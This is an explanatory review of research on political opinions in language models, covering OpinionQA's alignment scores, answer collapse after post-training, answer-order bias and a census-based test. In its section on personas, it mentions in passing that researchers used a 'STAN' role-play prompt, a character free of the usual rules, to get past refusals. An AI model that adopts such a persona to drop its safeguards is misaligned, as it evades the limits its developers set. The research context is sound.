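# Political opinions in language models: which way they lean, how stable they are, and whom they resemble

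## How a language model comes to express political opinions and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people ask them about politics. Their answers often favour some political positions over others, even when users haven't asked them to take a side. Researchers began to measure this tendency almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that, by February 2024, twelve studies had given language models the same online questionnaire, the Political Compass Test. All twelve included some version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT.

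Here, a stance is the position (for, against or neutral) that an answer expresses on an issue. The term describes the text and does not imply that the model holds a belief. A slant is a tendency across many answers to favour one political side, as judged by a stated measure or by human readers.

### From predicted words to one-sided answers

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary, each a word or fragment of a word, a probability of coming next. Software selects one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always selects the most probable token, so a repeated question gets much the same answer. At higher temperatures it picks at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. If "oppose" then has a probability of 60 per cent and "support" 40, repeating the question will produce contradictory answers,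 which a researcher who asks only once will not see. Röttger and colleagues judged that six of the twelve studies had very likely asked each question only once under random selection.

Developers first train a model solely to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model has learned how many kinds of writing continue, so it will probably follow the opening of a pamphlet against the death penalty with arguments against executions, and the opening of a tough-on-crime speech with arguments for them. Where one viewpoint dominates the training text, the model's probabilities reflect that imbalance, which is why Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, treat slant as an extension of patterns in human writing and not as a technical flaw. It is less clear whether a base model has a measurable slant of its own. Research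 reviewed in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) concluded that surveys could not establish one, because the answers varied too much with the phrasing of the prompt.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further, often on human ratings of its answers. This makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters preferred, and it can shape the model's political opinions even if nobody rated the answers for their politics. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model might argue for same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, though they add that their data cannot establish the cause. A model's default stance is the kind of reply it tends to give after post-training when a question favors no political side and includes no information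 about the user.

A model can therefore give consistently one-sided answers without believing anything. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, say that they do not regard models as having opinions of their own. They attribute the opinions in the answers to the people who shaped the model: the internet users who wrote the training text, the paid workers who rated answers, and the designers.

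A more serious objection to measuring a model's opinions starts from a 2023 argument by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that a base model is best understood as a role-player, able to produce a great many characters. If so, it makes little sense to assign it one set of opinions. Röttger and colleagues accept this for base models but reply that post-training specifies defaults, which can be measured. The assistants they tested gave the same answer on some propositions however they were asked, while on others each prompt seemed to draw from a wider range of opinions.

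### Lean, stability and resemblance

A headline that calls a chatbot left-wing may rest on a finding about lean, stability or resemblance. Lean is the political direction of the answers. Stability is whether that direction stays the same when the wording, answer order, task or user changes. Resemblance is how closely the answers match those of some group of people.

Which way a model leans, how stable its answers are and whom it resembles are separate questions. Suppose 55 per cent of a country opposes the death penalty, and a model answers "oppose" every time. The model leans the same way as the majority and is perfectly stable, but it represents the public poorly because its answers never reflect the views of the other 45 per cent. A model that always wrote a balanced essay would have no lean and would resemble hardly anyone.

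Published measures do not always separate the direction of a model's partisan answers from their consistency. Peng and colleagues combined the two into a single score. This is convenient for ranking 43 models, but any such score can be the same for different mixtures of direction and consistency. The term "consistency" also varies in meaning. Santurkar and colleagues use it to mean that a model matches the same social groups from topic to topic, not that it gives the same answer to a reworded question.

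### One question asked in several ways

The Political Compass Test contains the proposition "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes." A language model's response to it depends heavily on the researcher's method.

In the oldest approach, the researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and, instead of having it write an answer, records the probability that the next token is "A", "B", "C" or "D". Suppose the options run from strong support to strong opposition and receive 6, 12, 18 and 24 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent is spread over other tokens, such as "As" or "Sure", that would begin a sentence. Santurkar and colleagues discard that remainder, treat any "refused" option separately, and rescale the rest to add up to 100 per cent, which here gives 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. A single query therefore produces an opinion distribution that researchers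 can compare directly with poll percentages.

For base models this was sensible, because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, they followed instructions too poorly for their written answers to be interpretable. Assistants are different. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 questions on public issues to six of them and compared the most probable letter with the answer the model went on to write. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model the two disagreed 66.2 per cent of the time; for the largest, 13.3 per cent. Refusals explained much of the gap but not all of it. The probabilities were also easy to disturb. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the most probable letter for the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85 per cent of the time. (Models can also favour an option for its position or letter, a problem known as order bias.)

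In a forced-choice test, the model's written answer must name one of the options. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, gave models a position for and a position against on each of 107 American controversies and told them to pick one. They used six wordings and asked each 15 times. On average across five models, 17.3 per cent of answers supported the death penalty and 82 per cent opposed it.

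A percentage built from repeated prompts can look like a division of opinion when it reflects a quirk of one prompt. The 17.3 per cent in favour may be an example. It is very close to one sixth, the share that would appear if one of the six wordings drew the opposite answer nearly every time. Several other issues in the same list, including medical marijuana and the Iraq war, have averages of exactly 16.7 or 83.3 per cent.

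Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model picks a side only when forced, its choice is weak evidence about the model. Some models refuse to choose even then. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, declined to choose in 83.3 per cent of its answers on gun control, while the average refusal rate for other models was 0.2 per cent. Agree-or-disagree scales add another distortion. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns of acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement, which on the Political Compass proposition would look like support for executions. For that reason, it also collects free-text answers.

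When a model answers an open-ended question in its own format, researchers then have to classify the text. Röttger and colleagues asked models for texts such as a short opinion piece or a comment to a reporter, and had GPT-4 label each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-4 matched the labels almost perfectly on 200 replies that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. A label still omits much of a reply's content. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer that asked models whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. One answer from an Alibaba model favoured abolition because execution allows no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model, prompted to be neutral, gave strong arguments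 for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. A multiple-choice question would have recorded only the Alibaba model's choice, without its reasoning, and would have had no option that fit the Google model's answer.

Writing tasks are even less like a survey, since they do not ask for an opinion. In *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues took real users' requests for a blog post, a story or a rap and replaced the subject with a political issue, such as the ethics of the death penalty. Each model wrote 5,000 texts per issue, five for each of 1,000 such templates. Another model rated the texts on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable. The score for an issue is the share of favourable texts minus the share of unfavourable ones, so it ranges from -1 to 1. On the death penalty, the models scored between -0.51 and -0.47.

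A score of about -0.5 could mean that half the texts were against and half neutral, or that three quarters were against and a quarter in favour. *MillStone*'s averages come to about -0.65 on the same scale, but it tested a mostly different set of models and did not allow neutral answers. The questions also differ, because someone may think execution morally wrong in general and still want it available for the worst crimes.

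*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight procedures for getting survey answers from a model, using ten models, four surveys from the United States and Germany, and 32 million simulated responses. It also tested whether answers stayed the same when the answer options were relabelled and reversed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, restricting the written output to valid options scored 0.74, and letting the model write freely before classifying the text scored 0.76. The study aimed to predict particular people's answers from descriptions of them, so the ranking may not carry over to models' default stances. Still, the gap is large enough to warrant caution when comparing studies that asked in different ways.

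### What counts as left

These data can be classed as left-wing or right-wing only by comparison with a standard. The Political Compass Test provides its own. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers and no neutral option, and a weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The result is a point on a chart, which is easy to misread. The weights are secret, so *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) relies on a very accurate but approximate reconstruction of them.

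Survey populations are a better basis for measuring resemblance. Santurkar and colleagues compare a model's opinion distribution with the answers of Americans polled by the Pew Research Center, using a formula that treats answers as more similar the closer they are on an ordered scale. To compare a model with political parties, researchers can use voting advice applications, websites that match visitors with parties according to their answers on a list of policies. A party's voters may not share its programme, so a model that resembles the party may not resemble them. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer instead asked more than 10,000 Americans which way models' answers seemed to slant. This measures the slant users notice, but Hall concedes, in Harrison's account, that users may see an incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as biased.

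An answer's political position can depend on the measure used. The American raters saw the Alibaba model's case for abolishing the death penalty as left-leaning. But in *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues used self-described Democratic voters who volunteered on the website iSideWith for comparison, and these voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at -0.04. Models that oppose it at around -0.5 are therefore on the left by the raters' standard but some way from the typical Democrat.

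Capital punishment does not divide left from right in the European Union as it does in the United States, since every member state has abolished it and the mainstream parties on both sides accept abolition. The German statements in *Large Means Left* (2025) instead concern issues such as a general speed limit on motorways, rent controls, and whether to turn back asylum seekers who arrived through another EU country. One statement is that Germany should continue its military support for Ukraine, which would have made little sense as a party question before 2022. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, which gives the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, cautions that the test's designers had Western politics in mind and that its axes may not fit everywhere.

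### Roles, instructions and apps

In this field, a persona is a role that the prompt tells the model to play, such as a 70-year-old Republican. Santurkar and colleagues assign one by adding a survey answer that states the person's party, adding a short biography, or telling the model to pretend to be that person. The results measure how well a model imitates a group, not its default stance.

The distinction between prompts with and without a persona is not always clear in practice. Peng and colleagues describe their approach as persona-free, but to get past refusals they also used a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be "STAN", a character free of the usual rules. *Large Means Left* opens its German prompts by telling the model it is an honest bot that rates political statements with its opinion. Answers to that instruction may differ from answers to the question alone.

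Most researchers reach commercial models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send thousands of prompts and collect the replies. They can fix the temperature and leave out the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. The consumer app adds the company's own instructions to the same model, and may add notes from a user's earlier conversations or pages from a web search. In at least four of the twelve early studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, researchers typed questions by hand into a public chat page, so their results include the effects of whatever the app added at the time.

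Added text of this sort can change whether a model answers. In Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment, Claude Opus 4 stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments about the issue, even when the arguments were evenly balanced. A chatbot that searches the web before it replies may therefore take a side on a question that the same model declines to answer when it is given only the question through the API.

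## OpinionQA: comparing model answers with sixty groups of Americans

Most early tests of language models' politics gave a model contentious propositions or a political quiz and recorded which side its answers favoured. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know whose answers the models' were most like. Pollsters already record what different groups of people think, so they put a pollster's questions to nine models and compared the answers with the public's. Later researchers have often reused their dataset, OpinionQA, or their scoring formula.

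### From polls to a test for models

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Each poll has answers from roughly 2,500 to 10,000 members of the American Trends Panel, a standing group of respondents whom Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Pew knows traits of each member such as age, income, religion and party. Santurkar and colleagues used twelve of these traits to define 60 groups and calculated how each group had answered every question, using Pew's weights to correct for groups that were over- or underrepresented in the sample.

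Only some of OpinionQA's questions are political. The polls cover guns, immigration and climate change, but only four questions concern abortion. The polls also ask how often respondents worry about debt, whether they trust their partner with money, and how well the words "physically strong" describe them. A model's answers to these personal questions count towards its score, even though it has no debts or partner. The score therefore measures broad similarity to a group, of which political agreement is one part.

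The nine models, all now long out of date, came from OpenAI and a smaller developer, AI21 Labs. Four were base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The other five had gone through post-training: AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

For each question, the researchers listed the options in Pew's order and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. They set refusals aside because "Refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". People refused about 1.5 per cent of the time. The three text-davinci models gave "Refused" a probability of 2 to 4 per cent, and the base models gave it 13 to 21 per cent. The base models' higher figures need not reflect reluctance to answer, because a model that spread its probability evenly over five letters would also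 give "Refused" 20 per cent.

### Scoring the match

The score depends on the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement of answers needed to turn one opinion distribution into another. Moving 10 per cent of the answers to the next option counts as 0.1, and moving them two options counts as 0.2.

On a question with four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", a group's answers might split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model's 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Turning the group's distribution into the model's means moving 0.3 of the answers three steps, from the first option to the last, and 0.1 one step, from the second to the third. The distance is the sum of each share multiplied by the number of steps it moves, which is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0.

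With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, which here is 3. It would occur if the whole group chose one end of the scale and the model always chose the other. Alignment is one minus the distance as a fraction of this maximum, so in the example it is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. For two opinion distributions D₁ and D₂ and a set of questions Q, Santurkar and colleagues take the average:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = average over all q in Q of ( 1 − W(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1) )

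W is the Wasserstein distance. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible.

This distance suits survey questions because their options usually have an order. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be closer to the group than one that always answered "not at all". Measures that compare the distributions option by option treat the two models as equally wrong, but the alignment formula gives the first model 0.67 and the second 0. When the last option is a hedge, such as "neither good nor bad", the researchers place it in the middle of the scale.

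The scores are less intuitive when people disagree. Here is how several imaginary models would score against the example group, whose answers split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| The model's answers | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all four options | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always the second option | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always the first option, the group's most common answer | 1.0 | 0.67 |
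| The group's shares in reverse order | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the last option | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A model that always gives the group's favourite answer scores no better than one that leans the opposite way, and a model with no lean scores higher than both. So a low score may mean that a model disagrees with a group, or that it agrees with the group's majority too uniformly. A high score may mean only that the model's answers are close to random. Critics have emphasised this last point. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites evidence that political survey answers can become statistically random after correcting for models' preference for certain answer positions.

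A model's representativeness is its alignment with Pew's respondents as a whole, and its group representativeness is its alignment with one group. No model could score 1 with every group, because the groups disagree with one another. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against simply maximising the score, since a model that matched a population perfectly would reproduce that population's prejudices.

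Because OpinionQA's score averages over separate questions, it also can't show whether a model reproduces the connections between answers. Among real people, support for one policy often goes with opposition to another, and a model could get the overall support for both policies right while missing that connection. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. They tried to make a small model called phi-3 resemble ten groups, either by telling it to answer as a member of the group or by using versions further trained on text by members of the group. The further training came closer to people's answers on individual questions, while the instruction did slightly better at reproducing which answers go together. Neither method came close to the human pattern of connections.

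### Which groups the models matched

All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The comparison somewhat favors the groups, because each group is part of the public and its members disagree among themselves much as the public does, which raises its score.

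Santurkar and colleagues report that base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, whereas OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberals, the well educated and the wealthy. Their group scores for four OpenAI models, of which only davinci is a base model, include these:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
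| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.752 | 0.698 |

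The shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people appears only in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The earlier text-davinci-001 was as close to moderates as to liberals, and slightly closer to the poorest group than to the richest. The small text-ada-001 was closer to very conservative Americans (0.702) than to very liberal ones (0.688). AI21's post-trained model had much the same pattern as the base models. So post-training can move a model towards liberals, but in 2023 it did not always do so.

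The gaps between groups are also small. For text-davinci-003, the widest gap in the table is 0.060, between liberals and the very conservative. On a four-option question, that is equivalent to moving 18 per cent of the answers one option along. The gap between the richest and poorest groups is 0.016, equivalent to moving about 5 per cent of the answers, and for text-davinci-002 it is 0.006.

It would also be a mistake to read "closest to liberals" as "close to liberals". With a score of 0.721, text-davinci-003 matched liberals less well than davinci did, at 0.774. It ended up nearest to liberals because its scores with conservatives were lower still. (The comparison between these two models is a loose one, because text-davinci-002 and its successor came from a different base model.)

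The paper singles out people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers as groups that every model matched poorly. This is nearly right for the over-65s, who had the lowest score of any age group, or tied for it, in eight of the nine models. The ninth, text-davinci-003, matched people aged 50 to 64 very slightly worse. The widowed also scored at or near the bottom. The evidence is weaker for frequent churchgoers, since all four base models matched people who attend services more than once a week slightly better than people who never attend.

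Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the models may match older people poorly because of who rated their answers. OpenAI reported that hardly any of the workers who rated answers for an earlier model were over 65, and that most were young and had a degree. The researchers claim only that these workers resemble the people whose views the models reflect, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models. For age, their own scores count against the explanation. The base models, which were trained without raters, already matched the over-65s worst. In davinci, the over-65s scored 0.025 lower than the youngest adults. Young raters should have widened that gap, but in text-davinci-003 it was only 0.002. A simpler possible explanation is that older people write less of the internet text on which base models train.

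With gaps this small, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options could easily matter. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the options shuffled, text-davinci-002's score with moderates fell from 0.763 to 0.713, a bigger change than any gap between groups in its column of the table. But the political pattern in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is more secure than the small gaps suggest, because liberals were still the ideological group closest to both models and the very conservative were still the furthest away.

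The ranking of the models was less stable. With people aged 30 to 49, ada scored highest of all nine models under the standard prompt, at 0.825, and davinci scored 0.793. When the researchers added instructions and a sample question to show the format, davinci rose to 0.850 and ada, at 0.829, scored lowest of the base models. The large gap between the base models and OpenAI's post-trained ones persisted in every variation.

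### The same groups and newer models

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the comparison in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. They applied the same alignment formula to 15 models from the Claude, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, and reported group scores for the leading model in each family. These scores are much noisier than the originals because the study used only 38 of OpinionQA's questions and each group's score comes from a test set of four to six examples.

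Averaged over the five leading models, the very conservative were again the worst-matched ideological group, with a score of 0.768. Moderates (0.839) and liberals (0.837) were nearly equal, and the very liberal scored 0.807. The very conservative were the worst match for four of the five models, while a small OLMo model matched the very liberal worst. The newer models therefore seem to match both ends of the spectrum less well than they match moderates.

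People over 65 again had the lowest average score of any age group, 0.827 against 0.851 for adults under 30, and widowed people had the lowest of any marital status, 0.816 against 0.851 for people who had never married. The finding about wealth did not hold, as people with incomes under $30,000 were now the best-matched income group, at 0.849, and those with $100,000 or more the worst, at 0.823. Education made little difference, with postgraduates scoring 0.834 and people without a high school diploma 0.824.

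These data don't show whether newer models have stopped resembling the rich. The reversal could come from the newer models, the new method or the small sample. Kambhatla and colleagues obtained these group scores by prompting each model to state a percentage for every option, instead of reading the probabilities of the answer letters. A model that writes "70 per cent would say a lot" may be describing the public, which is a different task from answering the question.

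The age of the polls also complicates the comparison, because Pew's respondents answered between 2017 and 2021 and some questions refer to the politics of the time. One asks what has changed since President Trump's election. A model trained after 2024 could reasonably take that to mean the 2024 election rather than the 2016 one. A growing mismatch with OpinionQA may therefore reflect changes in the world, or in the public, as much as changes in models.

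### Collapse onto one answer

In 2023 the model with the most surprising scores was text-davinci-003. It was one of the newest models in the study, and OpenAI had trained it to suit human preferences, but it matched the public less well than far older base models did. This was mainly because it put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option for most questions, whereas people's answers varied even within one party. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, which no large group of Democrats would give him.

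Santurkar and colleagues then checked whether the model was giving one group's most common answer. They sharpened each group's opinion distribution by raising every share to the 1,000th power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This puts almost all the weight on the group's most common answer, so a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent becomes 100, 0, 0 and 0. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates much better than their actual ones. None of the other eight models showed this pattern to the same degree.

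This helps explain how the same model can look very liberal in one study and unrepresentative of liberals in another. If a study records only the top answer to each question, text-davinci-003 agrees with Democrats on many issues. Comparing whole distributions of answers shows that the model leaves out the Democrats who disagree with their party's majority. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature.

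Similar results soon appeared in other models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compared models before and after post-training on questions from a global opinion survey and a personality test. It measured entropy, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly. Average entropy was lower after post-training in every model. The study then shuffled each model's probabilities among the options, which kept the spread the same but changed which options were likely. The shuffled answers matched people's answers less closely, so spread alone seems to explain some of the base models' resemblance to people but not all of it.

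The OLMo models allow a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's because their developer released the same model at successive stages of training. Kambhatla and colleagues found that its alignment on OpinionQA fell from 0.850 as a base model to 0.726 as a finished assistant when they asked each question in five different wordings. It also fell with their other two methods. On the World Values Survey, however, the finished assistant did no worse than the base model with the five-wording method (0.753 against 0.745). Post-training can make a model less representative, but the effect depends on the questions.

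Collapse persists in much newer models. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three sets of survey questions, which included 100 contentious ones from OpinionQA. They told each model to answer as a member of a given group and measured entropy on a scale from 0, for a single certain answer, to 1, for an even spread. Human groups averaged 0.75, while the models' answer probabilities averaged 0.32, with GPT-4.1 furthest from the human level. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found the same problem in simulated respondents, with models consistently overestimating how common a group's main opinion was.

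Models that answer this uniformly may still contain good information about how people differ. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked models to predict how particular groups would answer a set of questions, including 100 from OpinionQA. It measured error as the share of predicted answers that would have to move to a different option to match the group's. GPT-4's answer probabilities had an error of 0.550, much worse than the 0.363 from guessing an even split every time. When GPT-4 instead wrote out its predicted percentages, the error was 0.229.

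An experiment in the same paper suggests why. The researchers told a model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate one flip. The probabilities it assigned to the tokens for heads and tails were far from the odds it had been given. The model did much better when it stated the odds or wrote out a run of 30 flips. Because the coin task has no political content, at least part of the collapse seems to come from how post-trained models assign probability to a single token. A 99 per cent approval rating for Biden is therefore weak evidence of strong partisanship, though it does show that almost every user who asks that question in that form will get the same answer.

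Models have continued to get better at stating what percentage of people would give each answer. In August 2026, *Emulate or Estimate?* compared base and post-trained models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates of human opinion distributions of any model tested. Post-trained models were generally better at this than their base models, the opposite of the result for answer probabilities.

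Estimates like these should not replace the original measure, because a model's estimate of public opinion can differ from its own answer. Liu and colleagues found that on about 28 per cent of questions, the option given the highest percentage was not the one the model itself was most likely to choose. In one misleading result they describe, an OLMo model's stated percentages matched Mongolians' answers more closely than those of almost any other nationality, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolians' answers and the model's percentages were spread almost evenly across the options.

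Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions, with weights chosen so that the model's actual answer usually remains the most probable. It did so for 95.6 per cent of questions, but the error against real groups rose from 28.8 to 33.8 per cent. The mixture may be useful for simulating a survey, but the plain answer probabilities are still more relevant for judging what a chatbot tells its users, even if they match the public badly.

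### Steering and consistency

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether assigning the model a persona would improve a poor match with a group, using 22 groups and 500 questions on which those groups disagree sharply. For each question, they kept the result from whichever of three persona prompts worked best (a survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group). The results are therefore a generous estimate of how much personas help, since a user would not know in advance which prompt to choose.

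Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, with the exception of ada. But scores tended to rise by a similar amount for every group, so the groups a model had matched badly before still had lower scores. After steering, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 with liberals and 0.748 with conservatives. The base model davinci scored 0.828 and 0.845. Even when told to answer as a liberal, text-davinci-003 matched liberals less well than davinci did, as one would expect if the problem was its habit of putting all its probability on one option.

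Kambhatla and colleagues found even less benefit from persona prompts in newer models. A single form of persona prompt changed average alignment on OpinionQA from 0.752 to 0.757 when they varied the wording, from 0.725 to 0.727 when they asked the same question repeatedly, and from 0.835 to 0.834 when the models stated percentages. Claude 3.5 gained on all three measures and Llama 3.2 on only one. A simple statistical correction helped far more. The researchers used real survey answers to fit a formula that converts a model's percentages into more realistic ones, and one to ten known distributions were often enough. The models' errors must be fairly regular for so little data to correct them. Later studies have examined when persona prompts work and when they produce stereotypes.

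Santurkar and colleagues also asked whether a model resembles the same people on every subject. They sorted the questions into 23 topics. For each trait, such as ideology or income, each of which had five groups, they found the group that a model matched best overall. The model's consistency score is the fraction of topics on which that group is also the best match, averaged over the traits. Scores ran from 0.388 for text-ada-001 to 0.622 for ada, with text-davinci-003 at 0.575. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the two models with a clear liberal tilt, were closest to conservatives on religion.

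The researchers conclude that the models express a patchwork of opinions, and they note that people's views can be just as mixed. The measure probably exaggerates the patchwork because it counts only the best-matched group for each topic. When groups differ by a hundredth of a point or less, a few questions can change which group matches best, and religion has just 12 questions and immigration 19. Kambhatla and colleagues asked newer models two questions per topic, which is too few to settle whether those models also express a patchwork. That would take the full set of 1,498 questions and an estimate of how often the best-matched group would change by chance.

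## The census test: when answer order explains whom a model resembles

In the earlier example, the imaginary model that best matched the group was the one that spread its answers evenly over all the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that many real models behave much like it. When they averaged out the effects of answer order and answer letters, most of what had looked like a model's opinion disappeared. If they are right, scores such as OpinionQA's mainly reflect how divided each group of people is.

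### Asking models the census questions

The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks households about topics such as age, education, health insurance and income. They put the questions to 43 models, from small base models such as GPT-2 to post-trained ones such as GPT-4, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. For comparison, they used the Bureau's anonymised records of about 3.2 million people.

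These questions ask for facts, such as whether a person has health insurance, so the answers cannot reveal a political slant. They are useful because the true distribution of answers varies widely from one question to the next. Americans are split almost evenly between male and female, but most answer "no" when the survey asks whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model with even a rough picture of the population should give an even split on the first question and a lopsided one on the second.

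The researchers measured how even each split was by its normalised entropy, which is entropy on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier. For a question with k options that receive shares p₁ to pₖ, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

An option with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. A group whose answers split 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 across four options has an entropy of 0.99, and one whose answers split 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has an entropy of 0.58.

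With the options in the Bureau's order, the entropy of a model's answers depended on the model and hardly at all on the question. On nearly every question, small models gave lopsided answers and large ones gave fairly even answers. This made the researchers suspect that the models were reacting to the layout of the questions rather than their content.

### A preference for the letter A

To test this, they asked each question with its options in every possible order. (They capped the number at 5,000 orders for the longest questions, and at 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query.) The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so each option took its turn as A. They define a model's A-bias on a question as

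A-bias = P("A"), averaged over all orders − 1/k

On questions with k options, a model that responded only to content would choose A 1/k of the time on average, for an A-bias of 0. A model that chose A 80 per cent of the time on a two-option question, whatever A stood for, would have an A-bias of 0.3.

All the models had a substantial A-bias, and post-training did not reduce it. It was strongest in smaller models, those with a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or fewer. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many men or far too many women, depending on which sex was listed first.

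The first option was always labelled A, so the researchers shuffled letters and positions separately in another experiment on some of the base models. Both letter and position affected the answers to most questions, but letter did so more often. The researchers suspected that small models favour A because it so often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the letter B with I, which begins sentences even more often, the small models came to favour I. With labels such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions grew stronger.

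### What remains after averaging

Suppose a model gives option A 80 per cent of the probability regardless of content. When asked for a person's sex, it gives 80 per cent to "male" in one order and 80 per cent to "female" in the other, which averages to an even split. A model that favoured "female" under either letter would still favour it after averaging. Averaging over both orders therefore removes a preference for letters or positions and keeps any preference for content. Even a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer each time can average to an even split, if it always picks the same letter.

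After averaging, the base models had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever their size. The entropy of post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were not generally closer to the population's. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, unlike OpinionQA's distance, does not require ordered options. Every model was closer to an even split than to the United States as a whole or to any of the 50 states. GPT-4 came nearest to the population, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

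Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, however, post-training tended to move the answers towards the census. Large post-trained models are the most like today's chatbots, so the near-uniform result may apply less to those chatbots than to GPT-2.

The researchers also had models fill in the entire questionnaire, giving them a summary of the answers so far with each new question. They then trained a classifier to tell the models' completed questionnaires from those of real people in the census. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time for every model.

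### Why an even split looks like moderation

A model that always splits its answers evenly does not favour any group, but OpinionQA's alignment formula gives it very different scores with different groups:

| The group's answers | Group's entropy | Alignment with an evenly split model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

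The last two groups hold opposite opinions and get the same score, because all that counts is how far a group's answers are from an even split. The gap between 0.93 and 0.63 is also five times the widest gap between text-davinci-003's scores in the OpinionQA table above. Fairly small differences in how divided the groups are could therefore produce the whole ranking. (Entropy is only an approximate guide to these scores. A group split equally between the two ends of the scale has an entropy of 0.5, but it scores 0.83 because the formula also takes account of how far apart the options are.)

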